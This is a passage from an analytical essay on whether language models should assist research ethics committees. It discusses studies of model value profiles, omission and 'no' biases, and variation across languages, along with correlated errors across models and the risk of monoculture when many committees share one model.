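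Zancanaro and colleagues call the model's reviews non-inferior to the human ones in agreeing with the editors' decision, but the sample is too small to support that. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points worse than the human reviewers to 17 points better. The editors presumably read the human reviews before deciding, which would give the human reviewers an advantage. The model may also have had an advantage, because it ran in a "deep research" mode, which normally searches the web, and could have found published versions of the papers. The team names Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini but not the versions it used.

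Agreement between reviewers is more relevant to consistency. When reviewing the same manuscript, the model and a person made recommendations with a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for two people. Zancanaro and colleagues infer that a model reduces the noise between reviewers. It may do so by giving roughly the opinion of an average reviewer, which would agree with most individuals more often than they agree with one another. That would make decisions steadier, but it could also exclude an unusual objection that is right, like the one raised by the committee in Klitzman's interviews that knew its hospital accepted only private patients.

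A journal's decision is also a weak standard of quality. All 40 papers were eventually published, including the 20 that this journal rejected. Mistakes in ethics review can do more harm than mistakes in journal review. The model recommended against rejecting eight of those 20 papers, which did little harm to anyone, but if an ethics committee approved a dangerous trial, the trial could injure its participants.

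*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* reports a similar exercise in which three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated research abstracts. Their ratings agreed well with one another and moderately with those of human experts, but were markedly less reliable on subjective criteria. Using one company's model to check another's may therefore be a less independent check than it appears.

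### How far the tests lag behind the models

The protocol and consent-form tests that name their models mostly used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4, all released between 2023 and mid-2025. By late 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6 and Anthropic had reached Claude 5, so the tested models were one or two numbered generations old. Even the data-reuse study that appeared in October 2026 used a model from April 2025.

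The error rates therefore don't reliably show what a current model would miss. In the Japanese test, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o raised the number of fully correct answers on aims and background from three to eight out of ten. Newer models don't always improve that much. Amugongo and colleagues found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 comparable overall, though GPT-4.1 did better on some of the harder questions. A current model would probably find more of the restrictions hidden in consent forms.

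Some of the failures would remain with any model. Even a more capable one would miss what its prompt tells it to skip and any information missing from the file. Greater ability also would not settle value questions, such as whether the $150 payment is appropriate, so a committee would need to know how the model tends to judge them.

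## Finding out which values the model applies

Two models can find the same facts in the opioid protocol and still recommend opposite decisions, because one gives more weight to a teenager's privacy and the other to a parent's claim to be told. A reviewer's value profile is the pattern of trade-offs the reviewer makes across many cases. For a model, the term describes only its recommendations and does not imply that the model cares about anything.

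### Where the values come from

A model's value profile has at least five sources, and a committee can directly change two of them at most.

| Source | Who chooses it | Can the committee see it? | Can the committee change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer | Rarely | Only by switching models |
| Example answers and human ratings | The developer, the people it hires and sometimes its users | Rarely | Only by switching models |
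| The developer's rules of conduct for the model | The developer | Yes, if the developer publishes them | No |
| Instructions sent with each protocol | The committee, or the vendor of the tool | Yes, unless the vendor hides them | Yes, if the vendor allows it |
| Past decisions used for fine-tuning | Whoever picks the files | Yes, if the files are its own | Yes, by retraining the model |

The text a model is first trained on can still influence it after later training. Developers often use human ratings to train a reward model, usually built from an ordinary language model, which then scores the main model's answers in the raters' place. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama scored words about individual achievement more highly, while those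 built on Gemma favored words about relationships. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based reward model gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to variations of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. One-word answers are very different from a judgment about parental permission, but these results suggest that two vendors could use the same raters and end up with models that have different values.

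Before the ratings stage, developers usually train the model to imitate example answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of small Llama and Qwen models through both stages and found that the examples changed them more than the ratings did. On immigration, one model moved 38 percentage points toward neutral answers when trained on one set of examples, and 15 points toward supportive answers when trained on another. Training on ratings then changed the stances little, because the two answers raters chose between usually expressed much the same values.

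Fine-tuning a model on a committee's old letters is also training on examples, so it would probably change the model's moral stances as well as its style. The letters are a one-sided record of the committee's values because they mostly list its objections and seldom mention the risks it considered and accepted.

Published rules are easier to inspect, but they can leave conflicts between values unresolved. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, which mention both "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" and "prevention of and protection from harm." These values conflict in the opioid study, and naming both does not determine how much each should count. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000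 scenarios that force a choice between values. The test exposed contradictions and gaps in developers' rules, and violations of the rules were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the people and algorithms that rank the model's answers during training have to choose between them.

Of the sources of a model's values, the committee's own instructions are the easiest to control. The committee can tell the model, for example, to accept studies that pay participants for their time at the local wage. It should still check that the instruction works, because Chandak and colleagues cite research suggesting that prompts have only a limited effect on a model's values.

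### Twelve models and 25 physicians

Chandak and colleagues' main experiment is about medical advice, which involves similar values to ethics review. They prepared 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and gave them to 12 models and 25 US physicians. In one, a doctor must choose between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily and letting the patient go. A language model drafted 110 cases, and physicians rejected 60 of them. Each model answered every case ten times in free text, with the options in random order, and each physician answered once.

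The researchers inferred values from these choices. They scored each option +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The four values were autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then looked for the weights that best explained each decision-maker's choices:

log(p / (1 − p)) = wA·dA + wB·dB + wN·dN + wJ·dJ

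Here p is the share of answers that favor the first option, each w is the weight of a value, and each d is the first option's score on that value minus the second option's. For the involuntary hold, d is positive for beneficence and nonmaleficence and negative for autonomy and justice. Someone who regularly chooses such options therefore tends to get a low weight for autonomy. The last step converts the weights into percentages that add up to 100.

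The physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7 percent. Four models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave it between 6.1 and 12.8 percent, and their overall profiles were farther from the physician group's than those of 95 percent of individual physicians. The other eight models fell within the physicians' range. The models also differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, although with only 12 models and 25 physicians, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

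When asked about each case ten times, the median model gave the same answer at least nine times on 82 percent of the cases. The physicians were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. The models were about as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians as on the others. This compares one model answering ten times with 25 different physicians, and one physician answering ten times might be just as consistent. But a hospital that replaced its physicians' opinions with one model's would still lose most of the disagreement among them.

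A reader might not notice this loss, because the models' explanations looked balanced. On average, the explanations mentioned 86 percent of the values at stake, with both sides counting equally, but the models still usually chose the same side as before.

Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions depended on wording. Paraphrasing a case changed fewer than 9 percent of decisions, compared with 3 percent when they repeated it unchanged. Reversing the ethical content changed 23 percent. They take this as evidence that the models respond to values, but more than three-quarters of decisions stayed the same after the reversal.

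The profiles also depend on how people score the options. When other physicians rescored them, the top-ranked value changed for six of the 12 models, but the order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed much the same. The finding that GPT 5.2 differs widely from this panel is therefore more reliable than any exact ranking of its values. The panel was a convenience sample, mostly from academic medical centers, and other doctors might weigh autonomy differently.

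### Preferring inaction and answering "no"

Some differences between models and people have more to do with how a question is worded than with values. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a range of models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they usually favored doing nothing. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, replicated this result and also found a bias toward answering "no".

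In dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points depending on whether the question was about doing something or not doing it. For the four models, the gap ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. People chose to help others about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models chose to help about half the time when helping required action, but 99 percent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

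Both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them, but the version without that training did not, and neither did a version that researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates omission bias from a real preference about the outcome by writing each dilemma in two forms. In one form of an example dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend will put it down only if the driver says so. In the other, the friend will put it down unless the driver objects. A model that recommends doing nothing both times has no consistent view on whether the deer should be put down. Across 218 such pairs, eight models did this between 6 and 55 percent of the time. The rates are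 high partly because the researchers selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree.

Larger models showed less omission bias than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49 percent in a small version to 11 percent in a large one. But the model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recommended intervening in both forms 23 percent of the time, which is just as inconsistent. The instructions also had effects a committee might not expect. Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average, while asking it to give a tentative answer and then argue against it increased the bias.

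In ethics review, omission bias could push a model in opposite directions at different stages. Before a study starts, doing nothing prevents it, so a biased model would tend to withhold approval. Once the study is running, doing nothing lets it continue, so the same model would tend not to recommend suspending it, even if the risk to participants were the same.

The bias toward "no" has more than one cause. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, varying the question, the answer labels and their order. The largest effect was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, which scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull. Of that, 0.70 came from a pull toward the word "no" and 0.21 from a pull toward whichever answer came last. Turning reasoning on removed most of this. GPT-5.6-Luna looked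 nearly unbiased on yes-or-no questions but leaned clearly toward the affirmative answer when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

Such effects were strongest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided, so wording could change its recommendation on protocols where it is similarly undecided. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about models' morals do not hold up. Free-text answers avoid much of this problem. When Huang let the models answer in their own words, two other models that classified the answers agreed on 99.3 percent of them.

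### Differences between versions and languages

A committee may not be able to rely on a model's value profile for long. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Naser that traced changes in moral values across successive releases of 14 models. It also cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that researchers repeated after two months under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so a committee might not learn that the model has changed.

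A model's verdicts also depend on the language of the case and the language it reasons in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, asked 13 models to judge everyday conflicts from an English-language forum and a Chinese collection. The models blamed the narrator in 40 percent of the English cases, compared with 54 percent for the forum's users, and in 30 percent of the Chinese cases, compared with 50 percent for human annotators. For nine models, the team varied the story's language and the reasoning language separately. Changing the reasoning language moved the share of harsh verdicts by about seven percentage points, and changing the story's language moved it by about three and a half.

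The models' moral priorities stayed in mostly the same order across languages, but the severity of their judgments changed. The change ranged from under three points for Claude Sonnet 4 to more than 20 for Baidu's Ernie. If this holds for ethics review, a model might list the same concerns about a protocol in English and Chinese but recommend approval more readily in Chinese.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of 13 models with judgments people made in their own languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation can't explain the gap, because the Hindi cases and judgments were originally in Hindi. A model that matches an American committee's values fairly well may therefore match an Indian committee's values poorly.

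The narrator's perspective can also affect the model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that shifts of perspective reversed 21 to 27 percent of verdicts, while edits meant to push the verdict toward or away from blame reversed only 9 to 12 percent. Protocols always present a study from the researchers' perspective, so it would be worth checking whether the model's recommendation changes when the study is described from a participant's perspective.

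### Where this could change a review

None of these experiments used research protocols, so their consequences for ethics review are inferences that a committee would have to test.

The low weight some models gave to autonomy could affect decisions about who may join a trial. Suppose patients with a fatal illness want to join a risky trial and understand the danger. A model with GPT 5.2's profile might recommend excluding them for their own protection, while one closer to the physicians' average might let them decide. Either recommendation could be reasonable, but members should know which one the model usually favors.

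In a placebo trial, participants may be harmed because the researchers withhold a treatment that works. People with omission bias judge such harm less severely than equal harm from an action. A model with the same bias might object to a drug that causes one serious injury in 100 patients and accept a placebo group in which one more patient in 100 gets seriously worse for lack of treatment.

A model biased toward answering "no" could give inconsistent advice about research that involves deception. If a psychologist wants to hide the purpose of an experiment until it ends, the office could ask the model whether the committee should allow this, or whether the committee should insist on telling participants beforehand. The model could answer "no" to both questions.

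Models may also react to which group a study concerns. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models and found biases about protected characteristics in all of them, with stronger preferences for marginalized groups in the open-source models. A model with such a bias might object more to a study of drug use in a minority neighborhood than to the same study elsewhere. The stronger objection could be justified if the neighborhood is so small that readers could identify people. It would be harder to justify if it were based on the study's possible effects on policy, which the US rule tells board members not to consider.

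How a reviewer judges adolescent consent depends partly on how much authority the reviewer gives parents. Li and colleagues describe a case in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The same model produced a judgment against the parents in English and in their favor in Chinese. This is only one example, but it gives a committee working in Chinese reason to check how the model treats parental permission before relying on results obtained in English.

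### A probing grid for the opioid study

A committee can measure some of these trade-offs with a small experiment. For the opioid study, the ethics office could write a one-page summary of the protocol and produce versions that vary the payment, the participants' age, and whether parents must give permission. Two versions that differ in only one feature form a matched pair, so a consistent difference between the model's recommendations on them must come from that feature.

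Every version should state that local law allows the researchers to leave parents out and that the committee has found the risk to be minimal. Otherwise the model might recommend changes because of what it assumes about the law or the risk, and the office would mistake this for a value judgment.

Four payments, two ages and two arrangements for parents give 16 versions. The office submits each version ten times, each time in a new session, and asks the model to explain in its own words whether the committee should approve the study or require changes. The table shows how many of the ten recommendations were to approve, using invented results.

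| Participants | $50 | $150 | $250 | $350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 15, without parental permission | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age 17, without parental permission | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Age 15, with parental permission | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Age 17, with parental permission | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

For 15-year-olds without parental permission, the model switches from recommending approval to recommending changes when the payment reaches around $100. For 17-year-olds it switches at about $200, and for 15-year-olds with permission at about $300. So two more years of age offset roughly $100 of payment, and a parent's permission offsets roughly $200.

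These figures are rough because the payments tested are far apart. The switch could lie between $50 and $150 for the younger group and between $150 and $250 for the older group, so the effect of age could range from almost nothing to almost $200. Adding payments in steps of $25 near each switch would narrow this range. Running the same 16 versions more often would help much less, since the model already gives nearly the same answer every time.

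At the study's actual payment of $150, with parents not involved, the model would nearly always recommend changes for the youngest participants and approval for the oldest. Its recommendation on the whole protocol might therefore depend on which age the researchers mention first.

Now suppose a second model ignores the payment and recommends approval whenever parents agree and changes whenever they are left out. Neither model would recommend approving a study that paid 15-year-olds $150 without parental permission. If the researchers cut the payment to $50, the original model would usually recommend approval and the second still would not. A committee that tested only the $150 version would think the two models had the same values.

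The office should repeat part of the grid in every language its committees use, and with the question reversed to ask whether the committee should withhold approval. It should also record refusals to answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to judge a dilemma, and the researchers pressed them to choose. A refusal is useful to an ethics office because it may mean that the model will not help with the protocols where members most want help.

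Members could answer the same questions for comparison. Each should see only a few versions, since anyone who saw all 16 would notice the pattern and might try to look consistent. The office could then check whether the model switches at payments within the members' range. But it shouldn't expect to measure each member's profile. Chandak and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 physicians, and could distinguish only 11 of the physicians' profiles from equal weights on all four values.

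### What the grid cannot show

The grid can show that a model treats parental permission as worth $200, but not whether it should. If members disagree with the model, either side could have the better judgment. The grid also can't show how the model weighs features that stay the same in every version. A model might handle payment and age as the members would and still give too little weight to the danger of a leaked recording.

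Chandak and colleagues note that the values a model states can differ from the ones it applies, and they cite evidence of a similar gap in physicians. If asked how much it values a teenager's autonomy, a model could write a thoughtful paragraph about respecting adolescents and then recommend parental permission in every version of the study.

The values a model applies in the grid may also differ from those it applies in real reviews. A one-page summary states the payment and the ages close together, while a real protocol might mention them 30 pages apart. The office may also ask only for a list of concerns, with no recommendation. The model's values will then show in which concerns it includes and which it puts first. A model could approve the $150 payment nine times out of ten in the grid and still put it first in every list. The office should therefore run the grid with the same request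 it plans to use in practice, and record the order of the concerns as well as any recommendation.

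## Estimating the effect of many committees using the same model

A committee that adopts a model needs to know how often the model is wrong and which way its recommendations lean. If hundreds of committees adopt the same model, it also matters whether they are all wrong about the same studies. Even if the model is more accurate than a typical committee, its widespread use can make it less likely that anyone notices a particular danger.

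### Bias and noise on a ten-point scale

Statisticians often score judgments by their mean squared error, the average squared distance from the right answer. For repeated judgments of one protocol, it splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the distance between the average judgment and the right answer. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgments around their own average.

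Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers rate the risk of the opioid study on a ten-point scale and the correct rating is 5. Committees rate it 5.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The model rates it 6.5 on average over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Who rates the study | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One committee | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
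| One run of the model | 2.25 | 0.09 | 2.34 |
| Average of five independent committees | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Average of five runs of the model | 2.25 | 0.02 | 2.27 |

The model beats a single committee because any one committee's rating may be far too high or low. When five committees average their ratings, the high and low ones partly cancel, which divides the squared noise by five. Averaging does not reduce bias, which makes up nearly all of the model's error, so averaging repeated runs of the model hardly helps. Averaging the ratings of just two independent committees would give an error of 2.25, slightly lower than the model's.

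Each committee could therefore reduce its own error by switching to the model, but if all five switched, the error of their average would more than double. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that something similar can happen in hiring. In their setup, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires would be better on average if neither used it. This is because the firm that hires second gets the ranking's second choice if it uses the same ranking as the first firm, whereas a fresh ranking would often give it a first choice.

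Committees don't compete for studies as firms compete for candidates, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Some reassuring results about hiring don't apply either. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a shared algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than separate ones, because the number of jobs is fixed. They contrast this with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor and a shared ranking would probably leave more actors without an award. Ethics approval resembles the awards, since ten committees can all refuse the same study or all approve it.

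The advantage of the five committees also depends on someone combining their ratings, and usually nobody does. Each site's participants are subject to the decision of one committee, which has an error of 4.25. Switching to the model would therefore improve the typical decision, even though the model is less accurate than the five committees' combined ratings.

Committees' errors are probably correlated as well, because members read the same guidance and share some assumptions. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* reviewers is *r*, their average is only as good as that of this many independent reviewers:

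effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.4, five committees are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and their average has an error of 2.33, practically the same as the model's. At higher correlations, the model has the smaller error.

All of this assumes there is a right answer. The chance that a recording leaks has a true value, even if nobody knows it, but there may be no right answer to whether $150 is too much to pay a teenager. An office can still measure how much committees' answers vary on such a question, but it cannot measure bias without choosing a standard. If it chooses the average committee, a model that gives more weight to teenagers' choices than most committees do will count as biased by definition. The formula also treats overestimating a risk as exactly as bad as underestimating it, which is a value judgment about how to weigh blocked research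 against injured participants.

### A flaw that every committee misses

Suppose the opioid researchers plan to keep named recordings on an unencrypted laptop, and each of the ten committees independently misses this kind of flaw 30 percent of the time. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If all ten instead rely on one model that misses this kind of flaw 10 percent of the time, and members add no checks of their own, the chance that all ten miss it is 10 percent.

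The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that committees miss flaws independently, but some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose one flaw in five is hidden well enough that each committee misses it 90 percent of the time, and each committee misses the other flaws 15 percent of the time. Committees still miss 30 percent of flaws on average, but all ten now miss about 7 percent of flaws.

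| Reviewers | Average number of the ten committees that miss the flaw | Chance that all ten miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent committees | 3 | 6 in a million |
| Ten committees, with one flaw in five well hidden | 3 | 7% |
| Ten committees relying on one model | 1 | 10% |

A modest change in the assumptions removes nearly all of the ten committees' advantage. The second row corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between committees' misses. Nobody has measured the real correlation. Measuring it would require sending the same flawed protocols to many committees and recording which flaws each one missed.

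A committee usually sends its objection only to the research team, so the objection also does little for the other nine sites unless the team fixes the problem everywhere. If the team fixes it only where a committee insisted, the study goes ahead with the flaw at an average of three sites, compared with an average of one if all the committees use the model. Ten independent committees would do as well as the model only if an objection led to a fix at every site about two-thirds of the time, or about 87 percent of the time in the version with hidden flaws. Institutions could therefore gain a good deal by sharing objections, whether or not they use a model.

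SUPPORT, a real trial, suggests how closely committees' judgments can coincide. It compared two ranges of blood oxygen in about 1,300 extremely premature infants between 2004 and 2009. According to OHRP, it ran at about 22 US sites and at least 23 boards reviewed it. Doctors ordinarily kept such infants' oxygen saturation between 85 and 95 percent and adjusted it to each infant's needs, according to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The trial instead assigned each infant to either the lower or the upper part of that range.

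Researchers from the NIH and the advocacy group Public Citizen later examined the consent forms that boards at 22 hospitals had approved. Twenty of the forms described the assigned ranges, explicitly or implicitly, as standard care. The trial's manual contained a sample form, NICHD's *Consent Form Template* (2005), which may explain some of the similarity between them. In 2013 OHRP decided that the consent process had failed to tell parents about foreseeable risks of blindness and death, but NIH leaders and the *New England Journal of Medicine* considered the forms adequate.

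Because of that dispute, SUPPORT is not a clear example of many boards making the same mistake. But whoever was right, the 22 approvals amounted to far fewer than 22 independent judgments. The allegation that started the investigation reached OHRP by email in May 2011, after enrollment had ended, so having many boards did not expose the disagreement in time to change what parents were told.

### Errors that different models share

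Most of the evidence suggests that different models' mistakes vary less than committees would expect. Choosing different products may therefore not be enough to avoid the 10 percent problem.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring shared failure by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If two tools each miss 10 percent of flaws and their errors are independent, we would expect 1 percent of flaws to get past both. If 5 percent do, the ratio is 5.

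In one experiment, they trained models to predict facts about people in a US census survey, such as whether each person had a job or health insurance. Sometimes the models learned from the same records and sometimes from separate ones. Across several datasets, sharing records generally raised the ratio, even where the models' error rates were nearly identical. An institution that compared only the accuracy of two ethics tools could therefore overlook that they fail on the same cases.

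Bommasani and colleagues also expected models built on a shared base model to fail together more than models trained from scratch. They found the opposite in their image experiments. They suspect that the base model's broader training kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of one small dataset. In all the experiments with a shared base model, the method of adapting it affected how much the resulting models failed together. Two ethics products built on the same model might therefore make different mistakes, but a buyer would have to test them to find out.

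Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' errors on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, the errors that remain may therefore be harder for another model to catch.

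Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have received no interview from any firm. With the models, about 20 percent received none, although some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job.

More recent studies use the formula given earlier to calculate the effective number of reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt.

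| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Ten human annotators on the same tasks (Kohli) | about 0.08 to 0.16 | 4.0 to 5.8 |
| Three leading models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same six and five weaker open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

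In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The human figures are estimates from pooled answers, but they suggest that people also share errors, though less than the models do. An annotator classifying sentences is a poor proxy for an ethics committee, partly because committee members influence one another.

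Using a different kind of software may not prevent shared errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. They collected 84 of one decision model's most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, and checked how three language models had graded the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent. Some of these "errors" may come from conventions that the human graders followed but that weren't in the instructions. Ethics committees also follow unwritten conventions, which every model might miss.

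None of these studies used research protocols. Sentence puzzles and essay grading have reference answers, which ethics questions often lack, and the correlation between models' errors could be higher or lower when the task is to spot a missing consent clause. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that a second model will catch what the first one missed.

### How a model's values could become the norm

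The calculations so far treat each review as a separate event. Over several years, reviews also affect the studies researchers propose and the examples later models learn from. This could happen in three steps.

1. **Researchers write to the model.** They learn what it flags, or run their drafts through it before submitting them, and remove whatever it dislikes.
2. **Approved studies become precedents.** Committees compare new protocols with the ones they know, and those increasingly follow the model's preferences.
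3. **Precedents become training data.** Developers fine-tune the next model on the approved files, or store them for retrieval, and that model treats the earlier preferences as normal practice.

Suppose a widely used model tends to flag payments of $150 to teenagers as undue influence. Researchers start offering $75 to avoid the delay that a flag causes. Five years later the files contain hardly any payments above $75, so a model trained on them might flag $100. No committee decided that $100 was wrong, and no study paid $150 and reported how it went. Kappa would still have risen, because the committees agreed more often.

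Tools for the first step already exist. Hosseini and colleagues mention an "IRB Draft Generator" that, according to its developers, writes a draft protocol from a brief description of the study, its hypothesis, eligibility criteria and design type. Nobody has independently validated it. If researchers draft with the same model that the committee uses for review, the application may look unusually complete to the reviewer because the draft and the review have the same gaps.

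Work on the whole loop is mostly theoretical. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which language models shape people's behavior and later models learn from that behavior, but calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown". *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that such a cycle will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that are hard to change, and reports real-world evidence that a loop between models and users reinforces users' beliefs. We don't yet know how much people's tendency to explore new ideas would counteract this convergence.

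The local precedents that Stark observed work in a similar way. But boards with different histories drift in different directions, whereas boards that shared a model would all drift the same way. When boards differ, researchers at a lenient one may produce evidence that proves a strict one wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan mostly defend relying on one algorithm, but they consider this failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to it. In their simplest model, people repeatedly choose between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a few unlucky results can make them all abandon the better option for good, whereas if separate groups keep separate records, some groups will probably keep choosing it. They prove that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to be wrong about which option is better if everyone shares a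 single record than if groups keep their own.

In ethics review, the two options might be interviewing teenagers with and without their parents' permission. If recordings happen to leak from the first two studies done without permission, a model that learned from those cases might recommend requiring permission everywhere. Nobody would then find out that studies without permission usually go well. The objection is weaker if some committees regularly depart from the recommendation, since Hedden and Raghavan note that even a small amount of randomness or variety can produce enough exploration. But these departures help less if researchers stop proposing such studies.

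### Women's exclusion from drug trials

Accepted views in research ethics have changed on important questions before. In 1977 the FDA recommended excluding women who could become pregnant from the earliest phases of drug trials, because the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. *The problem with one-size-fits-all medicine* describes how this protective policy unintentionally made men the standard subjects of research.

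Criticism grew in the 1980s. *Science policies and practice of including and excluding women from clinical studies* traces it through a Public Health Service task force, set up in 1983, which called in its 1985 report for more research on conditions that affect women. The NIH issued advisory guidance in 1986. *Advancing the inclusion of pregnant and lactating populations in HIV PrEP research* also credits the women's movement, and notes that in 1992 only 1,151 of the 14,799 participants in one large network of AIDS trials were women.

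In 1993, Congress required NIH-funded clinical research to include women, and the FDA withdrew its restriction. *Twenty years and still counting* quotes the agency's admission that the old guideline "may have led to a more general lack of participation of women" in drug studies. The FDA's new guideline allowed representative inclusion but did not require it. Pregnant and breastfeeding women remain underrepresented.

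The extent to which earlier trials excluded women is disputed. *Inclusion of women in clinical trials* reports an analysis by Meinert and colleagues in which nearly 68 percent of heart disease trials included both sexes, and women-only cancer trials outnumbered men-only ones by more than two to one. But a trial can include women and still have too few to show whether a drug affects them differently from men.

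A model trained in 1985 on approved drug protocols would have learned from many early trials without women. It might well have flagged a trial that included them as unusual and recommended the standard exclusion, with a sensible-sounding explanation about fetal risk. If committees everywhere had followed its recommendations, there would have been even less evidence about how drugs affect women, which would have made the exclusion harder to challenge.

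The case supports worries about entrenchment better than it supports local review. A central authority imposed the original restriction. The dissent that changed it came largely from advocates, politicians and government scientists, and there is no sign that disagreement between ethics committees played much part. A shared model would not have silenced any of those critics, but they needed data and examples to support their arguments, and these become scarcer when nobody approves an exception.

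### Standardization, correction and several models

The United States already sends most federally supported multi-site studies to a single committee. If that committee misses a flaw 30 percent of the time, every site goes unprotected 30 percent of the time, so replacing its judgment with a model that misses the flaw 10 percent of the time would be an improvement. For any one study, this is a good defense of a shared model, because the millionfold calculation compares the model with a system of many local reviews that has largely disappeared for such studies.

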